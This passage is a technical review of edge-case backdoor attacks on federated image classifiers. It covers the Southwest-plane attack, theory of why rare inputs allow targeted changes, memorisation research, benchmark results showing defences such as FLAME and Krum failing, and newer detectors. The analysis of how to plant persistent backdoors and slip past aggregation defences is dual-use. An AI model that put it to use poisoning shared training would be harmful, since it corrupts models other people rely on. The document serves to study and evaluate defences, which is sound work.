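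Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, tested this directly by planting handwritten digits as triggers in a CIFAR-10 model. When the attackers made no attempt to hide, two defences, Multi-Krum and FLAME, identified most of their updates and kept the success rate low. FLAME groups the clients' models by direction, discards the outliers and adds noise to the rest. This result appears to support the exclusion of p = 0, but Multi-Krum had also stopped the data-only attack with Southwest planes, which are supposed to be harder to detect. When the attackers kept their models close to honestly trained ones, the success rate against both defences rose to nearly 100%. In both papers, whether the attacker controlled the training made a clear difference. Neither paper compares tail images with foreign ones under the same conditions.

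Xu and colleagues also answer the point about practical use. A camera that reads traffic signs sees trees and house numbers all day, and any of these could serve as a foreign trigger.

Researchers disagree on whether images of Southwest planes are in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs. Wang and colleagues call their examples in-distribution, although they named their public code repository "OOD_Federated_Learning", and OOD usually stands for "out-of-distribution". Dao and colleagues describe edge-case triggers as "derived from out-of-distribution samples" and use this to explain why they found such backdoors generally more persistent than those with a fixed mark. Xu and colleagues instead place edge-case examples within the main task's distribution, and argue that a model that generalises well may therefore classify them correctly despite the attack.

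Part of the disagreement arises because "distribution" can refer to several things. Southwest planes are not rare in the world, as a simple image search found 245 photographs of them. CIFAR-10 contains none, so if P described only that dataset, their probability would be zero and the definition would exclude them. The definition makes most sense if P describes all the pictures that honest clients might plausibly contribute or meet in use. Nobody knows that distribution, and it changes with the clients taking part, so Southwest planes might stop being an edge case if an airport joined the training.

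Whatever the estimated probability of each input, a Southwest plane differs from a handwritten digit because it belongs to one of CIFAR-10's ten classes. An honest client with a few photographs could therefore teach the model the correct label. A digit has no correct label among the ten, so no honest client would have a reason to supply one. An edge-case backdoor replaces a right answer with a wrong one on inputs the model is meant to handle, which is more harmful than an odd answer to a picture outside its classes. A defender can also check whether the model labels these inputs correctly, provided that somebody thinks of collecting the pictures.

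## Why a model can be changed on rare inputs alone

A model uses the same weights to process Southwest planes and ordinary pictures, so it is not obvious how an attacker can change its answers on the planes without also changing its answers on the other pictures. Wang and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation alongside their aircraft experiment. The main idea applies even to a single layer, which multiplies its inputs by a table of weights.

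### One linear layer

Suppose a layer receives two numbers, a and b, and computes one score, w₁a + w₂b. If b is zero in every common input, an attacker can change w₂ without affecting those inputs' scores. To raise the score of a rare input (1, 1) by 3, the attacker adds 3 to w₂. A rare input (1, 0.1) is much closer to the common input (1, 0), so raising its score by 3 requires adding 30 to w₂.

This works for layers of any size. Let z be the rare input, written as a list of numbers. The span of the common inputs contains every list that one can make by scaling them and adding them up. Split z into a part s inside the span and a part u at right angles to it, and let r be the length of u. The attacker wants to add a matrix Δ to the weights that shifts the layer's output by v on z and by nothing on the common inputs. Since Δ has no effect on s, it must turn u into v. The norm ‖Δ‖ is the most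 that Δ can stretch a list of length one, so

‖Δ‖ ≥ |v| / r

The smallest possible change has norm |v|/r, and the matrix Δ = v uᵀ / r² achieves it. This matrix maps u to v and has no effect on vectors at right angles to u. Its norm is |v| when r = 1 and ten times larger when r = 0.1. When r = 0, no change to this layer can affect the rare input alone.

An input can be rare and still have r = 0. If the common inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the input (1, 1) may never occur in the training data, but its score is always the sum of their scores. The attacker therefore needs an input that is both rare and not a linear combination of the common ones.

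*Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (2025) proves that one poisoned training example can plant a backdoor in a linear model. If the example points in a direction that the clean data don't use, the poisoned model gives the same outputs as a clean one on all clean data. The attacker in that proof chooses the direction, but an attacker using photographs of real aircraft has to accept whatever r the photographs have.

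### From adversarial examples to backdoors

An adversarial example is an input with a small alteration, often too small to see, that makes an unchanged model give a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues proved that, under one condition, a limited change to one layer's weights would create backdoors in a network that has adversarial examples.

The theorem covers fully connected networks in which every layer's weight matrix has a norm of at most 1 and is followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a chosen layer with weights W, let h(x) be the list of numbers that enter it when the network processes picture x. Suppose there are k edge-case pictures, each with an alteration e, shorter than ε, that makes the original network give the target label. The lists h(x) for all the pictures, ordinary and edge-case, form the rows of a matrix. Its smallest singular value, ρ, is zero if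 any row is a linear combination of the others and small if one nearly is.

If ρ is above zero, there are new weights W′ that give every edge-case picture its target label, keep the network's answers on all the ordinary pictures, and satisfy

max |W h(x + e)| / |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ ‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε√k / ρ

The maximum runs over edge-case pictures x and ordinary pictures x′.

The upper bound follows from the linear layer. For the altered picture x + e, the layer outputs W h(x + e), which the later layers turn into the target label. To get the same output for the unaltered x, the attacker must shift the layer's output on x by v = W(h(x + e) − h(x)) without changing its output on ordinary pictures. Neither the layers nor ReLU can enlarge a difference, so |v| is at most ε. For a single edge-case picture, the smallest change to the layer that produces this shift has size |v|/r. Since ρ is never larger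 than r, this is at most ε/ρ. For k pictures, the attacker needs k shifts at once, whose combined size is at most ε√k.

The lower bound comes from comparing an edge-case picture x with an ordinary picture x′. The change must shift the output on x by v and leave the output on x′ unchanged, so it maps the difference h(x) − h(x′) to v. Its norm is therefore at least |v| / |h(x) − h(x′)|. Both the preprint and the conference paper print W h(x + e) in the numerator instead of v. This cannot be right, because the upper bound shrinks to zero with ε while the printed lower bound generally does not, and would end up above the upper one.

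With the numerator corrected, the lower bound gives attackers a reason to choose unusual pictures, because a picture that the layer can hardly distinguish from an ordinary one needs a large change. However, the bound assumes that the layer's output on ordinary pictures stays exactly the same. An attacker only has to preserve the final labels, so a smaller change may be enough.

The upper bound isn't necessarily small either. It is 2.8 when ε = 0.1, ρ = 1 and there are 784 edge-case pictures, as in the aircraft attacker's training set. That is nearly three times the largest norm the theorem allows for the original layer.

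Wang and colleagues conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains a major open problem. This holds for a defence that must rule out backdoored weights anywhere near the current ones. A server in federated learning only has to keep training from reaching such weights, which is a weaker requirement.

If ρ is above zero, a backdoor exists even in a network without adversarial examples, though it may require a larger change. This is because the attacker can shift the layer's output on the rare pictures by any amount, for instance to match its output on a real truck.

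### More pictures than directions

The theorem requires ρ to be above zero, which is possible only if the layer has at least as many inputs as there are training images. The last layer of the network in the aircraft experiment has 512 inputs, so it can receive at most 512 linearly independent lists of numbers. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the condition fails by a factor of almost 100. The network's convolutional layers take in more numbers, but they apply the same few weights across the whole image, and the theorem does not cover them.

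A reviewer of the paper by Wang and colleagues questioned the condition for a different reason. The numbers inside a trained network tend to be highly correlated, so its activation matrix usually has a much lower rank than its size would allow, which would make the upper bound vacuous. The group replied with a test on a fully connected network 2,000 units wide, in which 1,000 randomly chosen handwritten digits satisfied the condition. This answers the point about correlation for that network, but the full training set of 60,000 digits could not have passed, because it has more pictures than the layer has units.

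The linear layer still suggests why the attack works when the condition fails. Suppose b is typically about 0.05 in common inputs, not exactly zero. Adding 3 to w₂ raises the score of the rare input (1, 1) by 3 and that of a typical common input by 0.15. If this is the score for "truck", a typical common picture changes its label only if its "truck" score was already within 0.15 of the highest score. The attacker therefore only needs a direction in which common inputs are close to zero. This argument gives no guarantee for a real network, but unlike the theorem, it still applies when there are more pictures than inputs.

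It also fits the test in which honest clients held some of the Southwest photographs. Once a correctly labelled copy of the rare input is one of the inputs to be preserved, r is zero and the attacker can no longer change the answer on the rare input without also changing it on a preserved one.

### Searching a model for a backdoor

A defender might instead inspect the finished model. Wang and colleagues give two results on how hard this is. In both, the defender knows the correct function g and wants to find out whether the model f differs from it on any input.

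Their proof that this is NP-hard starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause in a list of m clauses, such as "A or B or not C". The proof turns each 3-SAT problem into a small network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. For each clause, the network adds the values of the three terms and caps the total at 1. It then adds the m capped totals, subtracts m − 1, and replaces a negative result with zero.

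With three clauses, a choice that satisfies all of them gives 3 − 2 = 1, and one that satisfies only two gives 2 − 2 = 0. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't change the result, because rounding each input to the nearer end never lowers the output. The network therefore has a nonzero output for some input exactly when the 3-SAT problem has a solution. Here g is always zero, so a fast method for deciding whether any given network differs from g would solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

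The proof is sound, though the group notes that the result may already have been known. It concerns the worst case, so it rules out a fast method for finding backdoors that works on every network, including those built to encode logic puzzles. It does not show that backdoors are hard to find in ordinarily trained networks.

The definition of a backdoor in this result is also very broad, since any difference between f and g counts, even an unintended error. The network at the start of the aircraft experiment misclassified more than a fifth of ordinary test images, so it would count as backdoored before any attack. And a defender who had a function that labels every picture correctly could use it instead of the model. In practice, a defender would ask something narrower, such as whether the model recognises the aircraft of each major airline. It is hard to think of the right question, but the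 defender could then answer it with a few hundred photographs.

The group's other hardness result concerns searches that follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input most increases the difference between f and g. Suppose a picture has n pixels, each with a brightness drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. One function outputs zero for every picture. The other outputs zero unless the average brightness exceeds 1/2, in which case it outputs the excess. Where both output zero, their gradients are also zero, so a search that starts there has no direction to follow. If the region where the second function is positive is tiny, a random starting point will almost never fall inside it.

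But a random picture has a one-half chance of being in the bright region, because every picture with an average above 1/2 has an equally likely negative with an average below 1/2. The preprint's proof puts the probability at no more than e^(−n/2), citing Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. That figure would be correct if the expected brightness were zero. As the proof stands, a search from a random picture starts inside the region half the time.

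A higher threshold repairs the argument. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the average of n pixels exceeds 1/2 by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). With a threshold of 3/4, t is 1/4 and the bound is e^(−n/8), or about four in a million for 100 pixels. The two functions still differ by 1/4 on an all-white picture. The conference paper by Wang and colleagues describes the region as "vanishingly small" where the preprint has "exponentially low", and the repaired argument supports either wording.

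The assumption that the data is uniformly distributed is very strong. Under it, a picture with an average brightness of 3/4 practically never occurs, but a photograph of a snowfield could easily reach that brightness. Real defenders would start their search from photographs instead of random pixels, and a trained network is rarely flat everywhere outside its backdoor. The repaired result shows that a backdoor can be undetectable by gradient search, but it does not establish this for the Southwest backdoor.

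### Wider and narrower networks

If backdoors use directions that ordinary pictures leave mostly unused, larger networks should be easier to attack because they have more such directions. The 2018 paper on backdoors in federated learning had suggested that spare capacity helps the attacker, and Wang and colleagues tested this on the aircraft task. They compared the standard network, VGG-9, with versions whose convolutional layers were half as wide and twice as wide. Doubling the width of neighbouring layers roughly quadruples the number of weights between them. The attacker changed only its own data and took part once every ten rounds.

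The backdoor was easier to plant in the wide network than in the narrow one. The group found the same pattern in a model that classifies the mood of tweets, where they varied the length of the lists of numbers representing each word and the model's internal state. The attack worked easily at lengths of 100 and 200 but was harder at 50 and 25.

The result is consistent with the linear-layer explanation but does not rule out another, that a wider network may learn everything faster, including false labels. Smaller networks were also worse at their main tasks, so an operator who shrinks the model as a defence loses accuracy on clean inputs.

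### Why networks learn lone examples

A network can store an exception because it has spare capacity, but this does not explain why training would make it do so when ignoring a few strange labels might be better. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner that ignores such labels will often do worse on new data.

Feldman calls an example's label memorised if the model predicts it after training on the example, but probably would not have if that example had been left out of the training data. If the model predicts the label with probability 0.95 when trained with the example and 0.10 when trained without it, the example's memorisation score is 0.85.

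The theory starts from the mixture of common and rare groups described earlier. Some groups are so rare that a training set of n examples contains only one picture from each. Learning that picture's label will help with future pictures if its group makes up about 1/n of all data, but will hardly ever matter if the group is much rarer. The learner can't tell these cases apart from a single picture, so it has to memorise both kinds to avoid missing the useful ones.

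Feldman turned this into a lower bound on a learner's error:

error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of lone examples that the model gets wrong)

τ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is a group's share of all data, and the averages are over the shares that groups might have. A group with share α appears exactly once with probability proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), so τ is the average share of the groups that appear exactly once.

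For a numerical example, Feldman takes 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, with the i-th most common group having a share proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group, and τ is about 0.47/n. A learner that fits none of them loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, when the best achievable error with ten classes is about 15%. (Multiplying 0.17 by 0.47 gives 8%, and lucky guesses among ten classes would account for the difference.)

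The bound also covers data with some false labels, in which case the loss from ignoring a lone example is multiplied by κ, the margin by which its given label is more likely to be right than any other. A learner should therefore accept a lone example's label if it is probably right, and an attacker can exploit this by supplying false labels. But if the training data contain many correctly labelled pictures from the same group, the learner can infer the right label from those and has no reason to memorise the false one.

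This argument doesn't quite cover the Southwest planes. A network trained on thousands of other aeroplanes would probably classify a Southwest plane as an aeroplane, so "truck" is not the most likely label and the theorem gives no reason to accept it. A learner could reject that label without losing accuracy. Ordinary training fits it anyway, because it pushes the model towards every label in the data, plausible or not. Feldman's theory explains why methods that fit lone labels generally perform well, and the attack relies on those methods fitting such labels even where doing so doesn't help.

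The attack matters only if the false label also carries over from the attacker's photographs to new ones. Feldman makes a similar assumption, called coupling, that predictions on members of the same group are correlated. The paper shows that coupling holds for linear models with many inputs if the groups are sufficiently uncorrelated. In terms of the linear layer, such groups point in nearly perpendicular directions and r is large, so a model can learn about one with little effect on the rest.

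### Evidence for and against the theory

Feldman and Zhang tested the theory empirically in 2020, and later work has refined it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes two of the theory's assumptions: that rare groups together make up a significant part of the data, perhaps 5–10%, and that the learner cannot distinguish genuine but unusual examples from noise. If a server had trustworthy outside information about the rare groups, the second assumption would not hold, and the server would not need to accept every lone label.

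*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tested this directly by training an image classifier with and without a penalty that stops memorisation. Some classes had far fewer training images than others. With the penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 images. The penalty sometimes improved results on larger classes, but not always. This supports Feldman's view that models need to memorise rare data, and suggests that memorisation is often unnecessary for more common data. But a class with 79 images is far less rare than a single unusual example, and a penalty this strong may also have blocked other kinds of learning.

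Rarity may also be better measured by how atypical a picture is than by how often it occurs. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) describes each picture as a feature shared by its class plus a pattern of its own. A network recognises a typical handwritten 3 by the shared feature, but can recognise a very odd one only by memorising its individual pattern. On this account, atypicality is what matters. This agrees with the linear layer, where the difficulty of the attack depends on r and not on how often the input occurs.

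*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of their features. If the effect of correct labels extends to new combinations, the effect of false ones might too, and a backdoor could cause errors on inputs outside the group the attacker chose.

Lycklama and colleagues connected memorisation with backdoors most directly. Besides testing common and rare inputs separately, they tested pictures of random noise, which a model can only memorise. Even with a size limit on updates, the model memorised the false labels almost perfectly in fewer than 100 rounds, and an attacker who changed only the training data did about as well as one who controlled the whole client. They conclude that these attacks exploit the model's capacity to learn rather than a weakness in the aggregation rule.

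They expect methods that limit memorisation, such as added noise, to make backdoors on rare inputs harder to plant. Such methods also reduce accuracy. In an experiment Feldman cites, training with differential privacy lowered it from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The theory predicts that the loss is largest for rare groups.

A more selective method might remove memorised labels after training. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found that networks often store a memorised example in only about five neurons or channels. They also trained networks to keep such examples in a set of neurons chosen in advance, and switching these off cut accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3%. This would presumably also remove a backdoor stored there, along with the correct labels the network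 had memorised from honest clients' rarest pictures.

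## The edge-case attack re-tested in a common benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested the Southwest backdoor under conditions they chose, and most later papers on backdoors did the same with their own attacks. In 2025, Dao and colleagues released BackFed, a benchmark that implements 14 attacks and 17 defences in a shared codebase. Their main comparison includes the edge-case attack, so it gives some idea of how far the 2020 results hold outside the original experiment.

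### Why earlier results were hard to compare

Some researchers let an attacker scale up its update in a single round. Others bring in one attacker at fixed intervals, as Wang and colleagues did, or include every attacker in every round. Papers also differ in how unevenly they divide the data among clients and in whether the server gives more weight to clients with more data. An attack may therefore look stronger than another only because it was tested under easier conditions.

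Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. Most attacks add their mark after rescaling the pixel values, whereas a real mark would be in the picture before that. The code for A3FL, an attack that keeps adjusting its mark during training, allowed pixel values that no picture can have, and the attack became much weaker once the group corrected this. Neither error can affect an edge-case backdoor, which adds nothing to the picture, but both distort comparisons with other attacks.

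New code can introduce errors. Lian and colleagues, for example, had to repeat all their CIFAR-10 runs with defences because the first version of their code mishandled some of the network's internal statistics.

### The conditions of the test

The benchmark divides CIFAR-10's training photographs unevenly among 100 clients, and the server draws ten clients per round. For handwriting it uses FEMNIST, a collection of about 805,000 digits and letters from 3,550 writers. Each writer counts as one client, and the server draws 30 per round. In both cases the attacker controls 10% of the clients. These clients take part only when the server draws them, and poisoned examples make up about a third of their training data.

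The attack starts after the model has converged under honest training, which takes 2,000 rounds on CIFAR-10 and gives 74% clean accuracy. The attack lasts 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. Before testing a defence, the researchers train the model with that defence and no attacker for a while, because a new aggregation rule changes how the model learns.

Dao and colleagues report the average attack success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the highest rate in any round. They also report the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds after the attack in which the success rate stays above 50%. Lian and colleagues point out that success while attackers are still sending updates measures exposure, and that persistence can be measured only in the rounds afterwards. Of the 19 studies of jointly planted backdoors that they reviewed, 12 report no period without attackers.

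Each peak success rate on CIFAR-10 matches a whole number of images out of 196 (50.5%, for example, is 99 images). Wang and colleagues had 196 Southwest test images, so the benchmark almost certainly reuses them and has the same weakness: they come from only 49 photographs.

### Half of the aircraft, nearly all of the handwriting

The table gives the edge-case results for seven aggregation rules. "Success" is the average over the last 30 attack rounds, and lifespans are in rounds.

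| Aggregation rule | CIFAR-10 success | Peak | Lifespan | FEMNIST success | Peak | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.6% | 50.5% | 0 | 91.6% | 94.0% | 198 |
| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 51.5% | 0 | 93.8% | 94.0% | 184 |
| Median | 50.7% | 99.5% | 26 | 88.5% | 93.0% | 50 |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3% | 79.6% | 15 | 93.0% | 96.0% | 36 |
| RFA | 54.0% | 78.6% | 39 | 96.5% | 97.0% | 139 |
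| Krum | 32.5% | 48.5% | 0 | 96.5% | 99.0% | 132 |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 100.0% | 133 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0 |

Under plain averaging, the attack misled the CIFAR-10 model on just under half of the test images. Its success rate peaked at 50.5%, barely reaching the threshold for measuring lifespan, so the lifespan of 0 does not show that this backdoor faded quickly. The handwriting backdoor was far stronger, and its success rate stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack.

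Norm clipping made almost no difference on either dataset. RFA and the trimmed mean did slightly worse than plain averaging on both. Dao and colleagues explain that the malicious clients mix their poisoned examples with many ordinary ones, so their updates differ only subtly from those of honest clients. A rule that limits outliers may then restrain honest clients with unusual data more than it restrains the attackers.

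The Krum result on handwriting conflicts with the group's conclusion that Krum is reliable against attackers who take part repeatedly. On FEMNIST, Krum limited a backdoor with a fixed added mark to 0.2%, but the edge-case backdoor reached 96.5% under the same rule. A defence that passes a test with added marks may therefore fail completely against natural triggers.

Attack success also varied widely between rounds. Under the median, it averaged 50.7% on CIFAR-10 towards the end of the attack but reached 99.5% in at least one round. Whether the model in use has a working backdoor could therefore depend on when the operator stops training.

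### Reversing the weights on which clients disagree

The robust learning rate rule (RLR) treats each weight of the network separately. The server counts how many updates would raise the weight and how many would lower it. If enough updates agree on the direction, the server applies the average change as usual; otherwise, it applies that change in reverse. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SPA*, describe this as a negative learning rate for the weights on which clients' directions differ most.

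Suppose the server requires eight of ten clients to agree on the direction of a change. Two attackers raise a weight by 0.5 each, while four honest clients raise it by 0.01 and four lower it by 0.01. The average change is +0.1, but only six clients raised the weight, so the server reverses the change and lowers the weight by 0.1, moving the model away from the attackers' goal. The server also reverses the updates of two honest clients who hold the only examples of something rare, if the other clients' updates to the weights involved point in random directions.

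On FEMNIST, this rule kept the edge-case backdoor at 0.0% throughout. The CIFAR-10 result is harder to interpret because the success rate was only 2.8% at the end of the attack, yet it reached 100% in some round and the lifespan is 133 rounds. These figures are consistent only if the success rate rose again after the attack stopped, and if lifespan counts every later round above 50% and not just an unbroken run. The model may also have sometimes collapsed and given the target label to nearly every picture, which would count as 100% success. The table doesn't report clean accuracy for those rounds, so this can't be confirmed or ruled out.

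Such a collapse is conceivable because RLR can greatly reduce accuracy on the main task. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with no attacker present, RLR reached a clean accuracy of 27.9%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. These figures appear alongside the FEMNIST results, but their caption doesn't include the dataset's name. The attack tests began from a model already trained by plain averaging, so RLR's accuracy may have been higher in those tests.

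In *FedBAP*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a smaller loss of accuracy in a different set-up, during an attack that used an added mark. RLR reduced clean accuracy from 85.77% to 79.55% on CIFAR-10, and from 59.39% to 46.50% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. It also gave little protection, since the attack still succeeded about 70% of the time on CIFAR-10. The loss of accuracy evidently depends a great deal on how often honest clients disagree and how much agreement the server requires.

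### Detectors, and what flagging everyone would achieve

A detector is meant to identify malicious updates so that the server can discard them before averaging. FLAME does this by rejecting outliers. DeepSight inspects each model for signs of its training data, on the assumption that a backdoored client's data is less varied than an honest client's. With BackdoorIndicator, the server trains the global model on a small extra task using unrelated images, then judges each returned model by its performance on that task.

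Precision is the share of flagged updates that are malicious, and recall is the share of malicious updates that the detector flags. Dao and colleagues measured both in rounds with at least one malicious client. These are the edge-case results:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 precision | Recall | Attack success | FEMNIST precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2.6% | 7.0% | 58.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
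| DeepSight | 5.4% | 7.7% | 49.7% | 38.0% | 56.7% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 13.6% | 99.2% | 24.4% | 24.5% | 32.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.5% | 83.5% | 35.4% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

BackdoorIndicator caught 99.2% of the malicious updates on CIFAR-10, but a server could do even better by flagging every client. To see what precision that would give, start with the chance that a round has no attacker. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and ten places, this is

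90/100 × 89/99 × … × 81/91 ≈ 0.33

The other 67% of rounds contain all the attackers. There is one attacker per round overall, so these rounds average 1/0.67, or about 1.5, attackers among their ten clients. Flagging every client in these rounds would give 100% recall and about 15% precision. BackdoorIndicator's precision of 13.6% is no better. In rounds without attackers, it flagged 99.1% of the honest clients.

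The attack's success rate nevertheless fell to 24.4%, probably because a server that rejects nearly every update hardly changes its model. But clean accuracy with BackdoorIndicator was 61.3%, the lowest of the six detectors compared.

On CIFAR-10, a detector that picked clients at random would have a precision of about 15%. FLAME's precision was only 2.6%. It mostly threw out honest clients and let the attackers through, so the attack did better than under plain averaging. On FEMNIST, with 30 clients per round, random picking would give a precision of about 10%. DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator did better than that, while FLAME and Multi-Krum did much worse.

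Multi-Krum was the best detector on CIFAR-10, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of attackers in each round, which a real server would not know. They write that it brought the edge-case attack's success rate below 20%, but their table gives 35.4%. Even with the correct count, it let through about one malicious update in six.

FLAME's failure may not generalise, even to similar experiments. Like BackFed, Lian and colleagues used CIFAR-10, the same type of network, and 100 clients with unevenly distributed data, ten of which took part in each round. In their test with an added mark and four attackers, FLAME missed only about 22% of the malicious updates. In BackFed's test with a fixed added mark, it missed more than 88%. The two tests differed in the number of attackers, how many examples they poisoned and how long they trained, and nobody has established which difference matters.

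### Why some backdoors outlast the attack

After the attack, only honest training can remove the backdoor. If it removes 1% of the attacker's remaining change to the model each round, half of the change is left after 69 rounds. At 0.1% per round, halving the change takes 693 rounds. A backdoor can therefore last long because it starts strong, because honest training removes it slowly, or both.

Dao and colleagues expect ordinary training to weaken an edge-case backdoor less than a fixed mark, partly because honest clients lack correctly labelled copies of the edge-case pictures and partly because the model learns something different from each attack. A fixed mark works because the model memorises one particular pattern, and this link weakens as the model keeps training on ordinary pictures with correct labels. An edge-case backdoor relies on natural features, which they expect to transfer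 better between pictures.

The group's results only partly support its statement that edge-case backdoors are generally more persistent. Under plain averaging, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of 198 rounds on FEMNIST, compared with 48 for the fixed mark, but on CIFAR-10 it lasted 0 rounds and the fixed mark 263. On FEMNIST, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer under four of the seven rules in the first table and the fixed mark under two, with one tie. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor lasted longer under two and the fixed mark under four, also with one tie. Even the 198-round lifespan is within the 100 to 200 rounds that Zhu and colleagues give as the usual decay time for conventional backdoors.

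Another explanation is the backdoor's location in the network. The 2022 attack Neurotoxin changes only weights that other clients rarely alter, so later honest updates leave them mostly unchanged. An edge-case backdoor might end up in such weights even if the attacker doesn't target them, since it can use directions that common pictures barely use.

Neurotoxin works less well when the attackers have different data. In BackFed's tests, each malicious client then chose different weights. Together these covered more of the network, including weights that honest clients do change, so honest training erased the backdoor more easily. Many earlier tests gave all malicious clients the same data, so they may overstate how durable the method is for an attacker who has taken over unrelated devices. Lian and colleagues could not get their version of Neurotoxin to match even an ordinary single attacker,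 though they note that it may have been less well tuned than the original.

### How the 2020 claims hold up

Wang and colleagues had found that norm clipping and RFA fail to stop an edge-case attack, and the benchmark results match theirs. Under both rules, the attack succeeded at least as often as it did under plain averaging. The handwriting results also support the broader claim that a backdoor on rare inputs can be both strong and lasting.

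Two other results are less favourable to the attack. The benchmark's attackers sent about one malicious update per round on CIFAR-10, ten times as many as in most of the 2020 tests, but still misled the model on fewer than half of the test images. The shorter attack (300 rounds instead of 500) or the different network may partly explain this. The backdoor also had no measurable persistence on CIFAR-10 under plain averaging, although Wang and colleagues had used the same dataset for their main example.

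Krum, by contrast, did worse in the benchmark than in 2020. In 2020, attackers who only poisoned their data failed against Krum on the aircraft task. In the benchmark, a data-poisoning attack reached 32.5% under Krum, but it used many more malicious updates.

Differences in the number of attackers can easily make such comparisons misleading. Lian and colleagues separated the effect of this number from that of the trigger by giving one attacker and several attackers the same mark. Going from one attacker to four or 14 raised the success rate in every configuration, by between 7.5 and 83.4 percentage points on average. Dividing the mark among the same attackers changed the success rate by at most 18.5 points in either direction, once both versions had the same tuning. The group did not test natural triggers, but there is little reason to think that extra attackers would help less with those.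 A fair repeat of the 2020 experiment would have to keep the number of attackers and their schedule the same.

### Tests under more realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object to tests in which attackers take part on a fixed schedule. If a server draws a tenth of the clients at random each round, the chance that it draws a particular client five times in a row is one in 100,000. Their own tests selected clients at random from a pool of 100, of which 1–10% were malicious. The clients had different computing power and unreliable connections, and the server used plain averaging with no defence.

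Six backdoor attacks that had looked almost uniformly strong in idealised tests gave very different results across datasets when re-tested. On CIFAR-10, several still reached high success rates, though these could vary widely between rounds. The edge-case attack stood out on Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, where it remained consistently effective with little loss of clean accuracy, while model replacement and Neurotoxin were much weaker. Because these records are tables rather than images, the result supports the general idea of attacking rare inputs more than its use against vision systems.

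The choice of plain averaging was deliberate. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms from companies and universities, 11 of which offer no protection against poisoning. The rows for plain averaging are therefore the relevant ones for most users of these platforms, unless someone adds a defence.

### Defences from 2026

In *FAROS*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a new detector of the same name against the distance-limited form of the edge-case attack. FAROS amplifies the largest components of each client's update, and does so more when the updates are similar, because a hidden attack is then harder to spot. It then finds the group of clients whose updates agree most and keeps only the updates that point in nearly the same direction as that group's average.

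The tests used 200 clients, with 20 per round. They included Scope, the earlier detector on which FAROS builds, and a second task with handwritten digits:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Digits attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 63.65% | 88.17% | 88.37% |
| Multi-Krum | 56.71% | 85.91% | 29.97% |
| Weak differential privacy | 15.75% | 72.11% | 85.02% |
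| Scope | 5.12% | 85.12% | 16.12% |
| FAROS | 2.67% | 85.87% | 3.78% |

Weak differential privacy limited the attack on CIFAR-10 but reduced clean accuracy by 16 percentage points. On digits it barely affected either the attack or clean accuracy. Both newer detectors, FAROS and Scope, did much better, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. In their discussion of the table, Hu and colleagues report attack success rates of 4.67% on CIFAR-10 and 5.78% on digits under FAROS, and 6.12% on digits under Scope. Depending on which figures are correct, the advantage of FAROS over Scope on digits is either about 12 percentage points or about a third of a percentage point.

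In *TASER*, the defence for drone swarms, each drone splits its own update into components of different frequencies, as an audio program does with sound. It identifies which components matter most for its own task and requests only those from its neighbours, without comparing clients with one another. With 20% of the clients malicious, this kept attack success below 20%, but lowered clean accuracy by about 5% on CIFAR-10 and almost not at all on handwriting. The paper attributes one of its two attacks to Wang and colleagues, but describes the poisoned data as containing a fixed trigger pattern, which an edge-case attack does not need, so it is uncertain how much of this result applies to unaltered pictures.

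Neither paper tests an edge-case attacker who knows about the new defence and adjusts to it, as Wang and colleagues did with the defences of 2020.

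## Old handwriting and traditional dress: errors that fall on minority groups

The Southwest plane task showed that an attacker can make a classifier fail on one rare kind of object. Two other tasks in the 2020 paper involve some people's handwriting and clothing.

### Sevens from Swedish church records

ARDIS is a collection of digits from 15,000 church records handwritten by Swedish priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In the first task, the attacker wanted a digit classifier to read the priests' sevens as ones. Wang and colleagues took 66 of the 660 sevens available for training, labelled them "1" and mixed them with 100 ordinary digits. The 3,383 honest clients held about 342,000 ordinary digits between them. With 30 places per round, each honest client took part about once in 113 rounds, while the attacker took part once every ten, about as often as 11 honest clients combined.

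Sun and colleagues had also trained a model to read certain writers' sevens as ones in 2019, with the same number of clients in total and in each round. Those writers came from the same collection as everyone else, whereas no honest client in the main version of the new task had a priest's seven. The model learned the new backdoor, but as in the aircraft task, the effect weakened when honest clients received correctly labelled copies of the targeted images.

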